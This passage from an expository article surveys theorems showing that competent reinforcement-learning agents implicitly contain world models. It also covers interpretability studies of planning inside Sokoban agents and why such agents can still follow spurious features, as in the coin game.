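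A second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of situations, all fully visible to the agent, in which every situation can eventually lead to every other. The world model is the set of transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation.

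A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

The proof offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability P. The agent can press button A and then try to have the door open at most r times in ten pulls, or press button B and try to have it open more than r times. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent therefore presses B as long as r is 6 or less, and A from 7 upwards. The point where it switches shows that P is near 0.7. An agent with some failures may switch a little early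 or late, so the estimate has an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the bound is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11, so the estimate lies between 0.39 and 0.61. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take goals more than 6,000 steps deep. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 51 is 0.022, more than twice the event's probability. An agent can therefore be quite competent by this standard and have learned almost nothing about rare events.

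A companion theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the next situation either satisfies or doesn't. It shows that the choices of even a perfect agent of this type give no useful bounds on any transition probability. For example, the agent has to identify which of two levers is more likely to open a door, but it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%.

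Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random behavior, which let the agents handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem suggests. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the recovery still worked because the agents did well on average.

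An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals than to handle a changed environment. Suppose one action always opens a door and turns on a light in the same step. The transition probabilities describe this fully, but they don't show whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door. An agent that knows them can reach any goal involving the door and the light. But if someone takes out the bulb, the agent can't tell from these probabilities whether the door will still open.

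### How far the theorems reach

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem shows only that the policy contains a model, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show whether the agent uses that model to plan. It also doesn't show how much training an agent needs to become competent enough for the theorem to apply.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent could meet the condition. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions based only on the present situation and goal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. Small shortcomings multiply, so an agent that is 99% as successful as possible at a step will succeed about half as often as the best agent if it has to repeat that step 69 times. This limits how accurate a model the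 2025 theorem can guarantee for such agents, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which needs the condition only up to a fixed depth.

Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals that depend only on that transition, and obtain a tighter bound when the agent rarely fails:

(1/(1 − 2δ)) × [1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)]

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random, but with a looser bound. The table compares the three bounds for P = 0.5 and a depth of 51.

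| Result | Error bound with failures up to 20% | Error bound with failures up to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Lu and colleagues, for a transition that passes the check | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cifuentes, for agents that may choose at random | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The check requires the examiner to already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, so it can confirm that the agent's behavior reflects something the examiner knows but can't reveal anything new. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a goal, the same behavior can look competent under a false model of the environment, so an observer can't tell whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one.

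They illustrated the difference in a maze with 625 positions. The agent consistently found a nearly optimal route when they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. This agent planned with an explicit model built from its experience, so the test shows that the check works but not that reward training would produce such a model.

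Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see, and the proof shows that the goals may require very little planning. An agent following the best policy for these goals acts at random after its first move. It uses the transition probability only once, to decide which half of the either-or goal is more likely to succeed. The result may not hold if the agent must also be quick, and it can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

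The theorems discussed so far assume that someone tells the agent which goal or environment it faces. Yamin and colleagues consider an agent that must infer from experience which environment it is in. If two environments look the same at some fork but require different actions there, a nearly optimal agent must remember something that tells them apart. For example, if the right action is better by 1, the agent always reaches the fork after five steps, γ is 0.99, and the agent's total loss is at most 0.1, then the distributions of its memory states at the fork in the two environments can overlap by at most 21%. This bound requires only that the agent be nearly optimal. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of special test goals.

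### What a single goal leaves undetermined

Most reinforcement learning uses one reward function, and an agent that learns values for a single goal may encode much less. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from the equation

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′)

where M(s′) is the reward for arriving in situation s′ plus the discounted value of being there. If three possible next situations are worth 0, 5 and 10, a value of 5 could mean that the action always leads to the middle one. It could also mean an even chance of the other two. Values for a second goal add another equation, and with enough different goals only one set of probabilities fits.

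In an environment with chance events, knowing the values for as many goals as there are situations is generally enough to determine where actions lead. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal isn't enough in some environments with four or more situations, even if its values are known for every policy and every discount factor. Without chance events, a single goal usually suffices, because situations tend to have different values, so an action's value identifies where it leads. A maze with a reward only at the exit is an exception. Squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so an action's value doesn't identify which of them it leads to.

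In practice, agents can learn a lot about their environment from a few goals. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions, then fitted a model of the arm to the agents' value estimates. The estimates were rough, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside the model came close to the best possible return on new goals, including reaching a certain speed of rotation, even though the original rewards depended only on position. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns had more accurate models (a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error).

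The original agents couldn't pursue a target speed themselves. A separate program had to extract the model and train a new policy on it, so the agents held information they couldn't use. In a second task, which involved a car on a hill, Letcher and colleagues compared agents trained on position with agents trained on speed. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with different goals encode similar models, but the extraction method could also have caused the errors the models share. They haven't tested the method on very large environments, and it applies only to agents that learn action values.

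### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether an agent plans using what it has learned. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent trained for 250 million moves. Its memory has the same grid layout as the board, and the network updates it several times before each move. They trained simple classifiers to read from the memory which way the agent would later push a box off each square, if at all. These did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. The decoded directions formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the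 targets. When the agent's initial route was blocked, it often replaced it with a longer one that worked.

The researchers then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They changed the agent's plan by editing its memory, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

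| Layer of the network | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random edits | Box takes the long route | Same, with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the plan in its memory also became more accurate. This extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when its plans became readable.

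In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a similar network builds its plans and identified 59 memory channels that store future paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

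Some of the weights between these channels extend a path by one square in the direction of the push. They therefore encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a transition model. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last steps, so another route can replace it. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it could solve a 40 × 40 level. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks that they trained separately.

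This is strong evidence that reward can produce planning without training the agent to predict the next situation. It is unclear how common such planning is. The agent's memory is laid out like the board, which suits Sokoban unusually well. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

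### Why competent agents still follow spurious features

The same results support an optimistic and a sceptical view of what reward can teach.

| Evidence | Optimistic reading | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem on changed environments | A robust agent must have learned a causal model | Training may never produce an agent that robust |
| Theorem on many goals | Competence at long tasks requires knowledge of the environment | The policy may encode this knowledge without planning with it |
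| Models extracted from value estimates | A few goals can be enough | The agent can't use the model for new goals by itself |
| Sokoban agents | Reward alone can lead to planning | The network's layout suits the game |
| Problems with random causal graphs | Reward can teach a general way to find causes | Every episode rewarded exactly that skill |

The optimists have the better case that model-free training can produce models, since the Sokoban networks contain parts of one and use them. But the sceptics have a stronger case about which parts an agent will learn. Agents learn the structure that their training makes them use, and the theorems guarantee only what an agent's competence has already demonstrated.

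The theorems are therefore compatible with the failures in the coin game. To satisfy the conditions of the 2024 theorem, extended to sequential tasks, an agent would have to do well when someone moves only the coin or only the end of the level. The agents saw neither change in training and did badly when the coin moved, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Adding levels with the coin in a random place supplied one of the missing changes.

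Another reason the 2025 theorem doesn't rule out this failure is that it concerns where actions lead and assumes the agent is given its goal. An agent may know exactly how far it can jump, which would help it dodge obstacles, and still run past the coin. The Sokoban agents had to base their plans on the targets because the targets' positions varied between levels. If the targets had been in the same corner in every training level, an agent could have learned to plan just as well with that corner as its goal.
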